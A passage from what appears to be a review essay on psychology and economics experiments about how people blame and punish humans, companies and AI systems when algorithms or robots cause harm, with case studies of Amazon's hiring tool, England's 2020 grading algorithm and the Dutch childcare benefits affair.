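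Blame for a malicious user, however, did not fall when a developer was also at fault. In another version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 87.54, the AI's at 49.19 and the developer's at 77.77. The ratings for Brown and the AI were almost exactly the same as when the story had no developer. Oddly, participants blamed a developer that knew about the danger no more than one that hadn't tested properly.

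Splitting the AI into two components lowered the user's blame more than adding a developer did. Each component drew about as much blame as the whole AI had, while blame for the user, Brown, fell to 28.23. This was nearly 17 points lower than in the first experiment, a bigger drop than chance would readily produce, although he had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over all the contributors named in a story. If so, a technical account of a failure that lists a model, a planner and several tools might make the user look less culpable than a plain account of the same events. Again, Brown's blame fell only when he had asked for money. When he ordered the hacking, participants rated his blame at 92.86.

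### The humanlike machine as a scapegoat

In 2020, Stanford's medical centre left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Its leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo tested whether this kind of excuse works better when people think of the machine as having a mind. Joo measured scapegoating as a fall in blame for one party as blame for another rises.

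In the first of three studies, 180 people read about wrongs based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share. Each extra point on a 7-point scale of mind perception was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

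In the second study, Joo changed the machine's description. Some participants read about an unnamed vaccine-allocation program, and others read about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old male who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. Participants blamed Tay about two-thirds of a point more than the unnamed program on a 7-point scale. But this time they rated each party separately, and those who read about Tay did not blame the company any less. If anything, they blamed the other parties slightly more.

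The third study again asked participants to divide 100% of the blame, this time for an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. One version described the AI as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions. Participants gave Tony a larger share of the blame than the unnamed AI (d = 0.35), and they gave the company a smaller share when the AI was Tony (d = −0.34).

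Joo treats this as partial support for scapegoating but urges caution, because the result depends on how the study measures blame. Part of the problem is that the shares must total 100%, so nobody can give the AI more without giving someone else less. This doesn't explain why the company's share fell and the programmer's did not. Joo suggests that people have a vaguer idea of what a company does, so its share is easier to reduce.

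The statistics for that finding are weak, however. In the third study, the p-values were .04 for the AI and .045 for the company, both from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, so a two-sided test would have been more appropriate for the company and would have given a p-value of about .09. With only 101 participants, the study provides tentative evidence that humanlike machines protect companies from blame, and it needs replication.

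Even Tony got a smaller share of the blame than the company did. In the bank story, participants also blamed the developer more than the AI, but they blamed the AI more than an ordinary user who had asked only for money. A company therefore has little reason to expect that people will mostly blame its machine.

Describing AI in ordinary humanlike terms probably doesn't shift blame much either. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Some versions described how AI systems "think" and make decisions, while others described the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Among the 718 people who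 read these articles, the wording made little or no difference. A fifth group changed its views of AI after reading warnings about catastrophic risks, so a single reading session can affect opinions.

The two sets of results are compatible. Joo gave a particular wrongdoer a name and a personality, while Hou and colleagues changed verbs and phrases in general articles. Small changes in blame would also not show up in a ranking of three parties.

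People may blame a humanlike machine more without being angrier. Joo did not measure anger, but participants liked and trusted Tay about as much as the unnamed program. Joo takes this as a sign that people may hold an AI responsible without the negative feelings they would have towards a human. That fits the hiring experiment in which participants judged a humanlike program more prejudiced but were no more outraged.

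### Drivers, soldiers and surgeons

Joo's studies changed only the description of the machine. When automation takes control away from a person, people seem to shift blame to the makers. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harms by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed human drivers and soldiers more than they blamed people who used an autonomous car or handed their duties to a robot. The less involved the person was in the harm, or the less the person knew about the programming that led to it, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

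Participants blamed drivers less and executives more both when they rated each party separately and when they divided up a fixed total. The separate ratings are the stronger evidence, because blaming drivers less didn't force participants to blame executives more. The finding also makes sense as a judgment about control, since people have good reason to blame the manufacturer for a crash that it could have prevented and the passenger couldn't.

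In a survey about surgical robots, *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, respondents held the surgeon most responsible when the surgeon controlled the robot, and the manufacturer most responsible for technical faults. For autonomous robots there was no clear majority, but the most common answer was still the surgeon, who had only a limited role in the decisions. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern, in which a nearby human absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, as part of a car absorbs the impact in a crash.

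### Sharing a job with an AI

Employees who work alongside an AI might end up in the same position. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. In the scenario, a bank employee processes loans with either a colleague or an AI, and an investigation finds that the team has made a mistake, with no indication of which partner was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (the partner was fully responsible) to 100 (the employee was fully responsible). In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged a stranger.

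| What the team did | Employee | Responsibility with a human partner | Responsibility with an AI partner | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated in lending (Experiment 1) | Oneself | 40.81 | 47.81 | 0.24 |
| Falsified clients' finances (Experiment 2) | Stranger | 51.42 | 64.59 | 0.71 |
| Misnumbered files (Experiment 2) | Stranger | 53.83 | 64.96 | 0.60 |
| Lent more than clients could repay (Experiment 3) | Oneself | 48.49 | 58.85 | 0.52 |
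| Discriminated in lending (Experiment 4) | Oneself | 45.30 | 55.64 | 0.46 |
| Discriminated in lending (Experiment 4) | Stranger | 55.08 | 64.10 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human. This held even when they were judging themselves, although people usually try to shift blame onto others. Participants judging themselves put most of the responsibility on a human partner. With an AI partner, they took slightly more than half in two of the three comparisons. In the first experiment, they still assigned the AI a little more than half, but less than they would have assigned a human.

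Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI as confined by its instructions and its place in the organisation, and this perception accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in responsibility in the second experiment. How much mind people saw in the AI did not explain the effect. This account differs from the motive theory of outrage. For example, people would somewhat excuse an employee who was constrained by a rulebook, even though that employee had a normal human mind.

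The slider limits what the experiments can show about where blame goes, because any responsibility that participants did not give to the AI automatically went to the employee. Participants could not blame the bank for pairing the two, or the vendor for supplying a biased model. When participants in the bank-hacking experiment could rate the developer, they blamed it more than anyone else. Some of the loan officer's extra responsibility might likewise have gone to the vendor if that had been an option. None of the four experiments was preregistered, although the effect appeared in all of them.

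Still, the format is realistic in that internal investigators often do ask which member of a team was at fault. An employee whose only teammate is software could take much of the blame. If people also accept more responsibility with AI partners than with human ones, as these participants did, they may not object.

### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined where people shift a machine's share of the blame when they can no longer blame the machine. Acting as jurors, 199 Americans each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. In one, a scammer's fake kidnapping call works because the AI has cloned a voice from a woman's TikTok videos and her husband fails to check the story. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it.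 They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be legally at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. In 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates it, some of its share later went to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". If participants had seen the AI as the company's product, they could have added its whole share to the company's.

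The wide range shows how hard it is to define a transfer. Suppose a juror assigns 40% of the blame to the company, 20% to the user, 20% to the victim and 20% to the AI. If the juror then divides the AI's share among the others in proportion to their existing shares, the victim's share rises to 25%, even though the juror may think no worse of the victim than before. The researchers also made the victims in the stories partly careless. Less blame would probably shift to victims in a case like biased hiring, where the women who applied had done nothing wrong.

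Small shifts in blame can matter a lot in court, however. If a victim loses $100,000 and a jury finds the victim 1% at fault, the victim can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence. In a third round, participants learned about rules of this kind and saw the financial result of their verdicts on a live calculator. They rarely changed a verdict enough to cross a threshold set by these rules.

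Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect their whole award from any party that deployed or used generative AI carelessly. If a jury shifted blame to a user with no money, the victim could then collect from the company instead. The proposal would not undo a shift of blame to the victim, whose own share would still be deducted from the award.

### Harmful creations as somebody's property

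People might also connect a machine's act to a person by treating the machine as that person's property, much as they hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite. In *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026), Stonehouse and Friedman tested whether harm itself makes people see the agent that caused it as someone's property, using seven experiments with 2,499 people. In most of the experiments, an inventor, Eliza, builds a living creature, Krugon, out of human body parts. While she is away, Krugon either harms a dog or helps one. Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owned Krugon when it had harmed the dog than when it had helped.

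In one experiment, participants could agree that Eliza deserved blame but did not own Krugon, yet they agreed more strongly that she both owned it and deserved blame, so calling her the owner was not just a way of blaming her. But when a circus captured and exhibited Krugon, participants thought Eliza had less claim to the profits if the creature was dangerous. Stonehouse and Friedman suggest that people sometimes say something is owned to indicate who must answer for it.

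The effect also appeared for an invented mould and a vine, but two supplementary experiments showed little sign of it for robots. One explanation is that people already assume robots belong to somebody, so harm can't make them seem much more owned. If the same is true of AI systems, people would see them as property even before any harm occurred. That would fit the heavy blame for the developer in the bank story, though participants in that experiment didn't rate ownership.

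### Testing the responsibility gap

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of the responsibility gap. An autonomous aircraft that can learn from experience and choose its own targets deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. Its commanders did not order the bombing and could not fully control or predict what the aircraft would do, so it seems unfair to blame them, but it also seems pointless to blame the aircraft.

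*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* argues that humans are clearly responsible for what military robots do, because engineers and officers put them on the battlefield for their own purposes and work with them. It says the hard question is which of these people is most responsible. The philosopher John Danaher is less confident. He describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a robot's act but nobody is a fitting target. As *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* explains, Danaher sees problems with making commanders answer for their robots. People may feel that the punishment doesn't fit what the commander did, strict rules may discourage useful inventions, and many organisations are too fragmented to have an obvious commander.

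This dispute is about whom it is fair to blame, and no survey can settle that. Experiments can only show whether people act as if nobody were to blame, and people mostly don't. Participants blamed the careless developer, the loan officer and the manufacturer's executives. They blamed Eliza for what Krugon did, although they generally thought she had little control over it. They even assigned Henry Brown nearly 50 points of blame out of 100 when he had asked for nothing.

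There is some evidence that people blame a person less when an autonomous system is also involved. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports experiments in which participants from the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold autonomous systems morally responsible, and partly excused the humans who worked with them. The humans were not fully excused in any of these studies.

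Carro and Lagnado also write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. However, the developer in their scenarios had either ignored a known danger or failed to test properly, and philosophers on both sides would agree that such a company deserves blame. The gap is supposed to arise when everybody has been careful and the system causes terrible harm anyway. The version in which the AI set its own goal comes closest to this, but participants in that version could rate only Brown and the AI. To test the claim properly, researchers would need a story in which the developer did everything that could reasonably be expected, and they would have to let participants say that nobody was at fault.

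If people did blame the careful developer in such a story, a defender of the gap could say they were being unfair. Brown's score suggests that this is a real possibility, since he had done little more than talk to an AI about his plans, and it's hard to see what he should have done differently. Philosophers describe the gap as leaving victims with nobody to blame. These experiments point more towards a different problem, in which people do find somebody to blame but sometimes choose a person who had little control over what happened.

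Those who build or use an algorithm can try to shift blame for the harm it causes. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* observes that engineers often say they only build the technology, while users say they only used it as its makers intended. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes some organisations that blamed their AI system and others that blamed another party. A court rejected the software company Workday's argument that it was merely a technical vendor and that only the employers using its hiring software were responsible for discrimination.

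## Whether people punish machines and those who delegate to them

Blame has little effect on a company unless somebody acts on it, and ratings are a poor guide to whether anybody would. When the wrongdoer is a machine, people may be rating a punishment that isn't even possible. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which people chose less severe punishment, such as fewer years in prison, for an AI that had set off a deadly bomb than for a human who had done the same. An AI can't be imprisoned, so the participants were presumably only expressing how bad they thought the act was.

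Economists prefer games in which punishment costs real money. In the basic game, one participant can gain by harming another or refusing to share, and someone else can then give up part of their earnings to reduce the wrongdoer's. The players are anonymous and usually never meet again, so the amount a punisher gives up shows how much the punishment is worth to them. To study machines, researchers can replace the wrongdoer with a machine, let the wrongdoer delegate a task to it, or have it advise the wrongdoer.

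*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) compares how often people punish selfish humans and selfish bots. A player called the Helper either split some money equally with a player who had none or kept all of it. If the Helper kept everything, a Punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half. 48% of Punishers did this when the Helper was human, and 42% did when it was a bot. The difference could be chance (p = .173), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 percentage points less punishment for bots to 2 points more. People may therefore punish bots slightly less often, but most people who would pay to punish a selfish person would apparently also pay to punish a selfish bot.

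Bots have no use for money, and participants in a preliminary study mostly disagreed that bots want it, but they agreed that bots behave as if they do. Punishers could also benefit themselves, because a fourth player later decided how much money to entrust to them. Fining a bot seems to signal the punisher's fairness about as well as fining a person does. People who had punished a selfish human earned 21 percentage points more trust than people who hadn't, and the advantage for punishing a selfish bot was 19 points.

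### Delegating a task to a machine

Companies are more likely to hand a decision to a machine than to be replaced by one. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating this way. At a German university, 149 students each solved ten visual logic puzzles, then chose whether another participant's pay would depend on their own answers or on those of an agent. The agent was another person in the session for 76 students and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, so neither agent was the better choice. They picked one answer at random, and the affected participant got extra money only if it was right.

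The affected participants could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, or €4. They chose an amount in advance for each of four cases, based on whether the decision-maker had delegated and whether the answer was right. The table shows the average change in pay.

| Answer | Available agent | Student used own answers | Student delegated | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Person | +20.28 | +20.94 | .720 |
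| Right | Algorithm | +23.78 | +27.00 | .106 |
| Wrong | Person | +7.29 | +8.26 | .559 |
| Wrong | Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 | .041 |

All the averages are positive, so participants typically rewarded the decision-maker even after a wrong answer. The lower punishment that Feier and colleagues describe is therefore, on average, a larger reward. After a wrong answer, students who had relied on the algorithm got 4.43 units (44 cents) more than students who had relied on themselves, while students who had delegated to a person got only 0.97 units more.

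Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, because delegating made a significant difference with the algorithm but not with the person. However, a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ reliably, and the researchers don't report testing whether these two do. Judging by the p-values in the table, the gap between the two effects, about 3.5 units, has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance (p of about .2).

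Even if the effect is real, participants may have slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome, rather than being more lenient about failure. Students who delegated to the algorithm also got 3.22 units more than self-reliant students when the answer was right, nearly as large an advantage as when it was wrong.

The experiment also gave people little to be outraged about, because students gained nothing from a wrong answer and could not have known that the agent would get it wrong. Its results are better evidence of how people treat an honest mistake than of how they treat an employer whose software rejects women.

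### Following a machine's advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which people knowingly took money that could have gone to a good cause. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) while a carbon-offsetting charity got nothing, and keeping 60 points while the charity got 40. Before choosing, some of them read advice from another participant or from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to pick either the selfish or the generous option.

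Another 633 people, a representative sample of Americans, then judged these choices. For each combination of advice and choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points, and every point they spent took three from the decision-maker. One in ten of these judges had a decision carried out for real. They spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice when the decision-maker had received no advice. With advice, the averages were:

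| Advice before the selfish choice | From GPT-4 | From a person |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Selfish advice lowered the punishment by about a fifth, and generous advice that the decision-maker had ignored raised it. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made no detectable difference. This null result is much more informative than most because the confidence interval is narrow. For selfish AI advice compared with selfish human advice, it runs from about a third of a point less punishment to just under a third of a point more. A difference at either end of that interval would have changed the decision-maker's pay by at most about four pence.

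The judges did hold selfish decision-makers slightly more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice rather than a human's. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), the average rating was 35.74 for AI advice and 37.79 for human advice. Leib and colleagues describe a gap between perception and behaviour, since people assign more responsibility for following an AI but don't punish it more. They suggest that the judges may not have wanted to pay for extra punishment, or that they thought less about the adviser when they could punish only the decision-maker.

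The judges may have punished in line with their views on responsibility, which hardly differed between the two kinds of adviser. They rated selfish people who had ignored generous advice about 20 points more responsible than those who had followed selfish advice, and spent about 1.8 points more on punishing them. At that rate, a 2-point difference in responsibility should change punishment by less than 0.2 points, which is within the confidence interval.

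The result also fits the motive theory of outrage. The person who kept the money looked equally greedy whether a person or an AI had recommended it, so the theory does not predict milder punishment after AI advice. By contrast, observers can easily believe that an employer who installs a biased hiring program never wanted to discriminate.

### Less anger when a robot keeps the money

A game can also measure anger at a real loss. *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2020) used a trust game, in which an investor receives $10 and decides how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A trustee who keeps everything betrays the investor's trust. The 387 participants, mostly undergraduates, played one of three versions, in which the trustee was a human, a robot whose share went to nobody, or a robot whose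 share went to a human who made no decisions. Participants knew that the "robot" was a program that copied a randomly chosen response by a human trustee to the same investment.

Investors trusted all three about equally, sending $6.01 to humans and $6.11 and $6.18 to the two kinds of robot. Their average anger afterwards was also similar, at 1.72, 1.80 and 1.51 on a 5-point scale. But anger rose more steeply with losses when the trustee was human. The standardised slope, which would be 1 if anger rose perfectly in step with losses, was 0.60 for humans, 0.28 for robots that kept money for nobody and 0.42 for robots with a human beneficiary. The difference between humans and robots was significant (p = .033).

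Combined with the reported averages and spreads, these slopes imply that an investor who lost $6 would report anger of about 2.8 if the trustee was human and 2.2 or 2.3 if it was a robot. This moderate gap disappears from the overall averages because many investors broke even or made a profit and had no reason to be angry.

Schniter and colleagues argue that betrayal by a robot provokes less anger because nobody has decided to treat the investor badly. They expected frustration, by contrast, to depend only on how much money people made. Frustration did not differ significantly between the versions, but it too rose most steeply with losses to a human. With only about 70 investors in each version, there is only weak evidence that robots reduce anger in particular rather than bad feeling in general.

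Investors in this game could not punish anybody. Schniter and colleagues suggest that weaker anger may also lead people to keep dealing with an unreliable robot longer than with an unreliable person. They did not test this, since each participant played only once. If they are right, a faulty system could lose customers more slowly than a dishonest employee would.

### Wanting to punish a machine without expecting it to work

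In surveys, many people say they want to punish a machine that caused a harm. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), 3,315 Americans read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. Participants also wanted to punish the people and organisations connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer.

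People assigned a machine also rated, on scales from −2 to 2, what punishing it would achieve and whether they would grant it the preconditions for legal punishment.

| Question about AI and robots | Average |
|---|---|
| Would punishment achieve retribution? | −0.89 |
| Would it deter them from future offences? | −0.75 |
| Would they learn from what they did wrong? | 0.55 |
| Should they be allowed to own assets? | −0.96 |
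| Should they have physical independence? | −0.55 |

A machine without assets can't pay compensation, and it's hard to imagine a criminal sentence for a machine that has no independence to lose. Lima, Cha and colleagues see a contradiction in people's attitudes, because people want to punish machines but believe it would be largely pointless and oppose giving machines the assets and independence that would make it possible. The researchers connect this contradiction with Danaher's retribution gap.

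The contradiction is probably weaker for many individuals than the averages suggest. The wish to punish machines had a standard deviation of 1.28, close to the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 3, so many participants must have wanted no punishment and many others a lot. People who wanted more punishment also tended to have more faith that it would achieve deterrence (a correlation of 0.34) and retribution (0.28). So some of the people who doubted that punishment would work did not want it.

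Participants believed that machines could learn, but those who believed this most strongly did not favor punishment more than the others did (r = −0.02). This suggests that participants did not use "punish" to mean "correct".

Another problem with the comparison to humans is that participants who read about a machine answered the questions about the purpose of punishment before the story, while those who read about a human went straight to the story. Someone who has just said that punishing robots achieves nothing may be reluctant to recommend it, so the questions could have widened the gap between machines and humans.

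Punishing a machine seems to leave people less satisfied than punishing a person. In a pilot study for *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that people regard machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it. In their next study, people who punished a machine felt a weaker sense of justice afterwards than people who punished a human. Later studies replicated only some of these findings, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines "does not consistently restore a sense of justice".

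Researchers have tested two possible reasons why people may be reluctant to punish machines. Punishment is meant partly to tell wrongdoers that they have done wrong, and partly to make them suffer for it. A machine that can't understand the message or suffer is a poor target for either purpose. Reprogramming a hiring system might prevent more harm than dismissing a recruiter, but it would do little for a rejected applicant who wants somebody to feel sorry.

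Ungless and colleagues (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap" in serious cases, where legally punishing either the AI or a human proxy leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. People whose wish to punish is unsatisfied could lose it over time or direct it at somebody else. Lima, Cha and colleagues ask whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish the machine. Testing this is perhaps the most useful experiment that this group of studies has left undone.

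### If delegation makes punishment less likely

Punishment deters people only if they expect it to outweigh what they gain by doing wrong. If delegating to a machine reduced the punishment they expected, some people would delegate harmful decisions that they would not have dared to make themselves. Feier and colleagues worry that companies could use algorithms in this way, and they recommend making companies, and ultimately individuals, liable for the harm.

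Their own participants showed no sign of such a strategy. Of the students who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .28). Students delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. However, they had nothing to gain from a wrong answer and no experience of how others would judge them, so a company's lawyers might well behave differently.

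In Leib and colleagues' study, selfish advice reduced punishment only slightly compared with what people gained by choosing selfishly. On average, choosing selfishly earned 40 points more than choosing generously. Without advice, the selfish person lost about 16 points to punishment and the generous person about 6, because judges spent a little on punishing even generous choices. Selfish people therefore lost about 10 more points to punishment but still came out well ahead. After selfish advice, that difference in punishment fell to about 6 points, whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

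People also don't seem to object much to the choice to delegate. In the economic games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants behaved about as generously when a partner had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over at random (0.53 against 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour).

Delegating to a machine can make people more dishonest even if it doesn't protect them from punishment. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15% were when they delegated the reporting by setting a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. The researchers attribute this to people feeling more comfortable cheating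 when they don't have to spell out the lie. When people had to write instructions in plain language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

Given these findings, the danger of delegation depends less on how outsiders react. A manager who tells a pricing system to maximise profit may feel innocent of whatever it does next, even if customers are ready to punish the company in full.

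### Small fines and large companies

Real money makes these games more serious than ratings, but the sums are tiny. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, a judge could take at most £2.40 from a decision-maker. A regulator's fine or a lost contract can threaten a company's survival, and people may think harder about whether a company deserves that than about whether a stranger deserves to lose a few pounds at most.

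Punishment is also much easier in a laboratory, where the experimenter asks participants how much they want to punish, than in ordinary life, where nobody asks rejected job applicants what the employer should pay. Leib and colleagues add that people may punish more readily in an anonymous game than they would outside the laboratory, because they don't have to confront anybody, or less readily, because they have to give up their own pay.

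A participant who spends a point to punish a wrongdoer knows that the wrongdoer will lose three, whereas a customer who leaves a bank over its lending software costs the bank almost nothing and has to find another bank. Boycotts and protests work only if many people join, so each person can reasonably leave the effort to others.

Taking points from an individual hurts that individual, whereas a fined company may pass the cost on to shareholders, customers or staff who had no part in the decision. When the player is a machine, researchers have to decide who, if anyone, its gains and losses affect. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviews more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and reports that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. An experiment with 1,198 people then compared these arrangements.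 A game in which a bot's losses affect nobody is a poor model of a company whose owners profit from its software, and anger at the robots in the trust game rose more steeply when a person received the money.

None of these games involved discrimination, where the evidence for an outrage deficit is strongest. Researchers could test this by paying participants to choose between a fair selection method and a more profitable one that disadvantages women. Either a person or an algorithm would make the selections, and observers could spend their own money to punish the participant who chose the method.

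## How the public has reacted to real systems

Cases outside the laboratory have real stakes, and they can show whether people get angry when software does harm, and at whom. But because nobody randomly assigns the public to a biased program or a biased person, these cases can't show whether people would have been angrier if a person had done the same thing.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Bigman and colleagues open their paper by comparing two news stories. Women had accused Walmart of underpaying them and passing them over for promotion, and Amazon had built a hiring program that marked women down. Both provoked outrage, they write, but Amazon's program "seemingly elicited less moral outrage". They did not count articles, posts or complaints, so the comparison is an impression, which motivated their experiments.

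The public learned about Amazon's recruiting program in October 2018 from Dastin's Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Five anonymous sources who knew the project said that a team in Edinburgh had been working on it since 2014. The team built 500 models and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models gave higher scores to résumés with verbs that male engineers tended to use, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's" and to graduates of two women's colleges.

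Amazon discovered the bias in 2015 and edited the models to ignore those terms, but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Executives lost hope and disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

According to Dastin's sources, Amazon had scrapped the program well over a year before the public heard of it. Public anger therefore can't have stopped it, although Bigman and colleagues write that Amazon scrapped it "amid outrage". The case is not evidence about whether weaker anger leaves a biased system running longer.

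The comparison with Walmart is also lopsided. The lawsuit against Walmart began in 2001, and the lawyers tried to represent about 1.5 million women, some of whom described in public what their managers had said to them. Nobody has identified a woman who lost a job because of Amazon's program. Amazon said its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the program's recommendations. A difference in outrage could easily come from the size of the harm, or from whether reporters had victims to interview.

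### Exam grades in England

In 2020 an algorithm used to grade students in England provoked street protests within days. The government had cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then worked out a spread of grades for each school, based mainly on its results in the previous three years, and assigned the grades by rank. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade had little chance of getting it. In very small classes, which are more common in private schools, the algorithm relied on the teachers' estimates, which tended to be generous.

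On 13 August, students received A-level grades set by an algorithm. These grades decide university places, and about 39% of them were lower than teachers had estimated. Students gathered outside the Department for Education and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave in and let students have their teachers' estimate, or the algorithm's grade if that was higher.

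Protesters against England's 2020 A-level grading algorithm were angry at people as well as at the algorithm, and many wanted the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to resign. Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) analysed about 18,000 tweets about the grading and found that people wrote about the algorithm, the government and the exams regulator, Ofqual, as if each of them had done the harm. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed the algorithm, telling pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. The algorithm had done roughly what Ofqual designed it to do, keep grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the government removed the Department for Education's top civil servant, while Williamson stayed in his post for another year.

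Hardly anyone thought that the algorithm or its designers disliked poor students, so ill will can't have been what made people so angry. But this is weak evidence against the motive theory, because the theory concerns the anger of observers, and most of the protesters had lost something themselves. A student who has just lost a university place has plenty of what Batson and colleagues call personal anger.

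The following summer allows a rough comparison with human decisions. The government cancelled exams again, and this time teachers decided the grades without an algorithm. One of the main complaints in 2020 was that the algorithm favoured private schools. Compared with 2019, the last year of normal exams, the algorithm widened private schools' lead over comprehensive schools in A and A* grades by nearly 3 percentage points, and the teachers' grades in 2021 widened it by more than 6. Newspapers criticised the gap, but there were no protests on the scale of those in 2020.

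The milder reaction in 2021 may be simply because teachers raised grades at both kinds of school. Most students at the schools that fell further behind still did better than they would have expected, whereas in 2020 a student could compare a grade with the teacher's higher estimate. This explanation doesn't require people to tolerate from teachers what they won't tolerate from an algorithm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

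A much worse harm went on for years in the Netherlands before it became a national scandal. From 2013 the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning program to score applications for their risk of error or fraud. Officials then manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Until 2018, not having Dutch nationality could raise a family's score. When officials found a mistake, even a missing signature, they often demanded back everything the family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their savings and sometimes their homes.

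The program was only one part of this. Officials also pursued families because they had used a particular childminding agency, and the authority demanded everything back under its own strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

Outrage even helped cause the harm. In 2013 Dutch journalists revealed that gangs had been bringing Bulgarians to the country to claim benefits they weren't entitled to, and the public and parliament demanded a tougher line on fraud. Because people were angry at the supposed cheats, families whom the tax authority then accused of cheating could expect little sympathy. Each family saw only its own letters and couldn't know that thousands of others had received the same ones.

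In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated more than 200 families far too harshly, but the report drew little attention. The complaints became a scandal only after journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, a persistent lawyer and two members of parliament pursued them. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state promised at least €30,000 to each wronged family, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again in the March 2021 election and gained a seat.

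Most of the anger was at officials, ministers and the politicians who had called for harshness. The algorithm became prominent later, especially after Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* in October 2021, nine months after the government fell. For most of the long silence before the anger, people didn't know that an algorithm was involved or that anyone had done anything wrong, so the silence doesn't show that the Dutch judged the algorithm leniently. For the same reason, their later anger was largely a reaction to what people had done.

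### Grok's extremist posts

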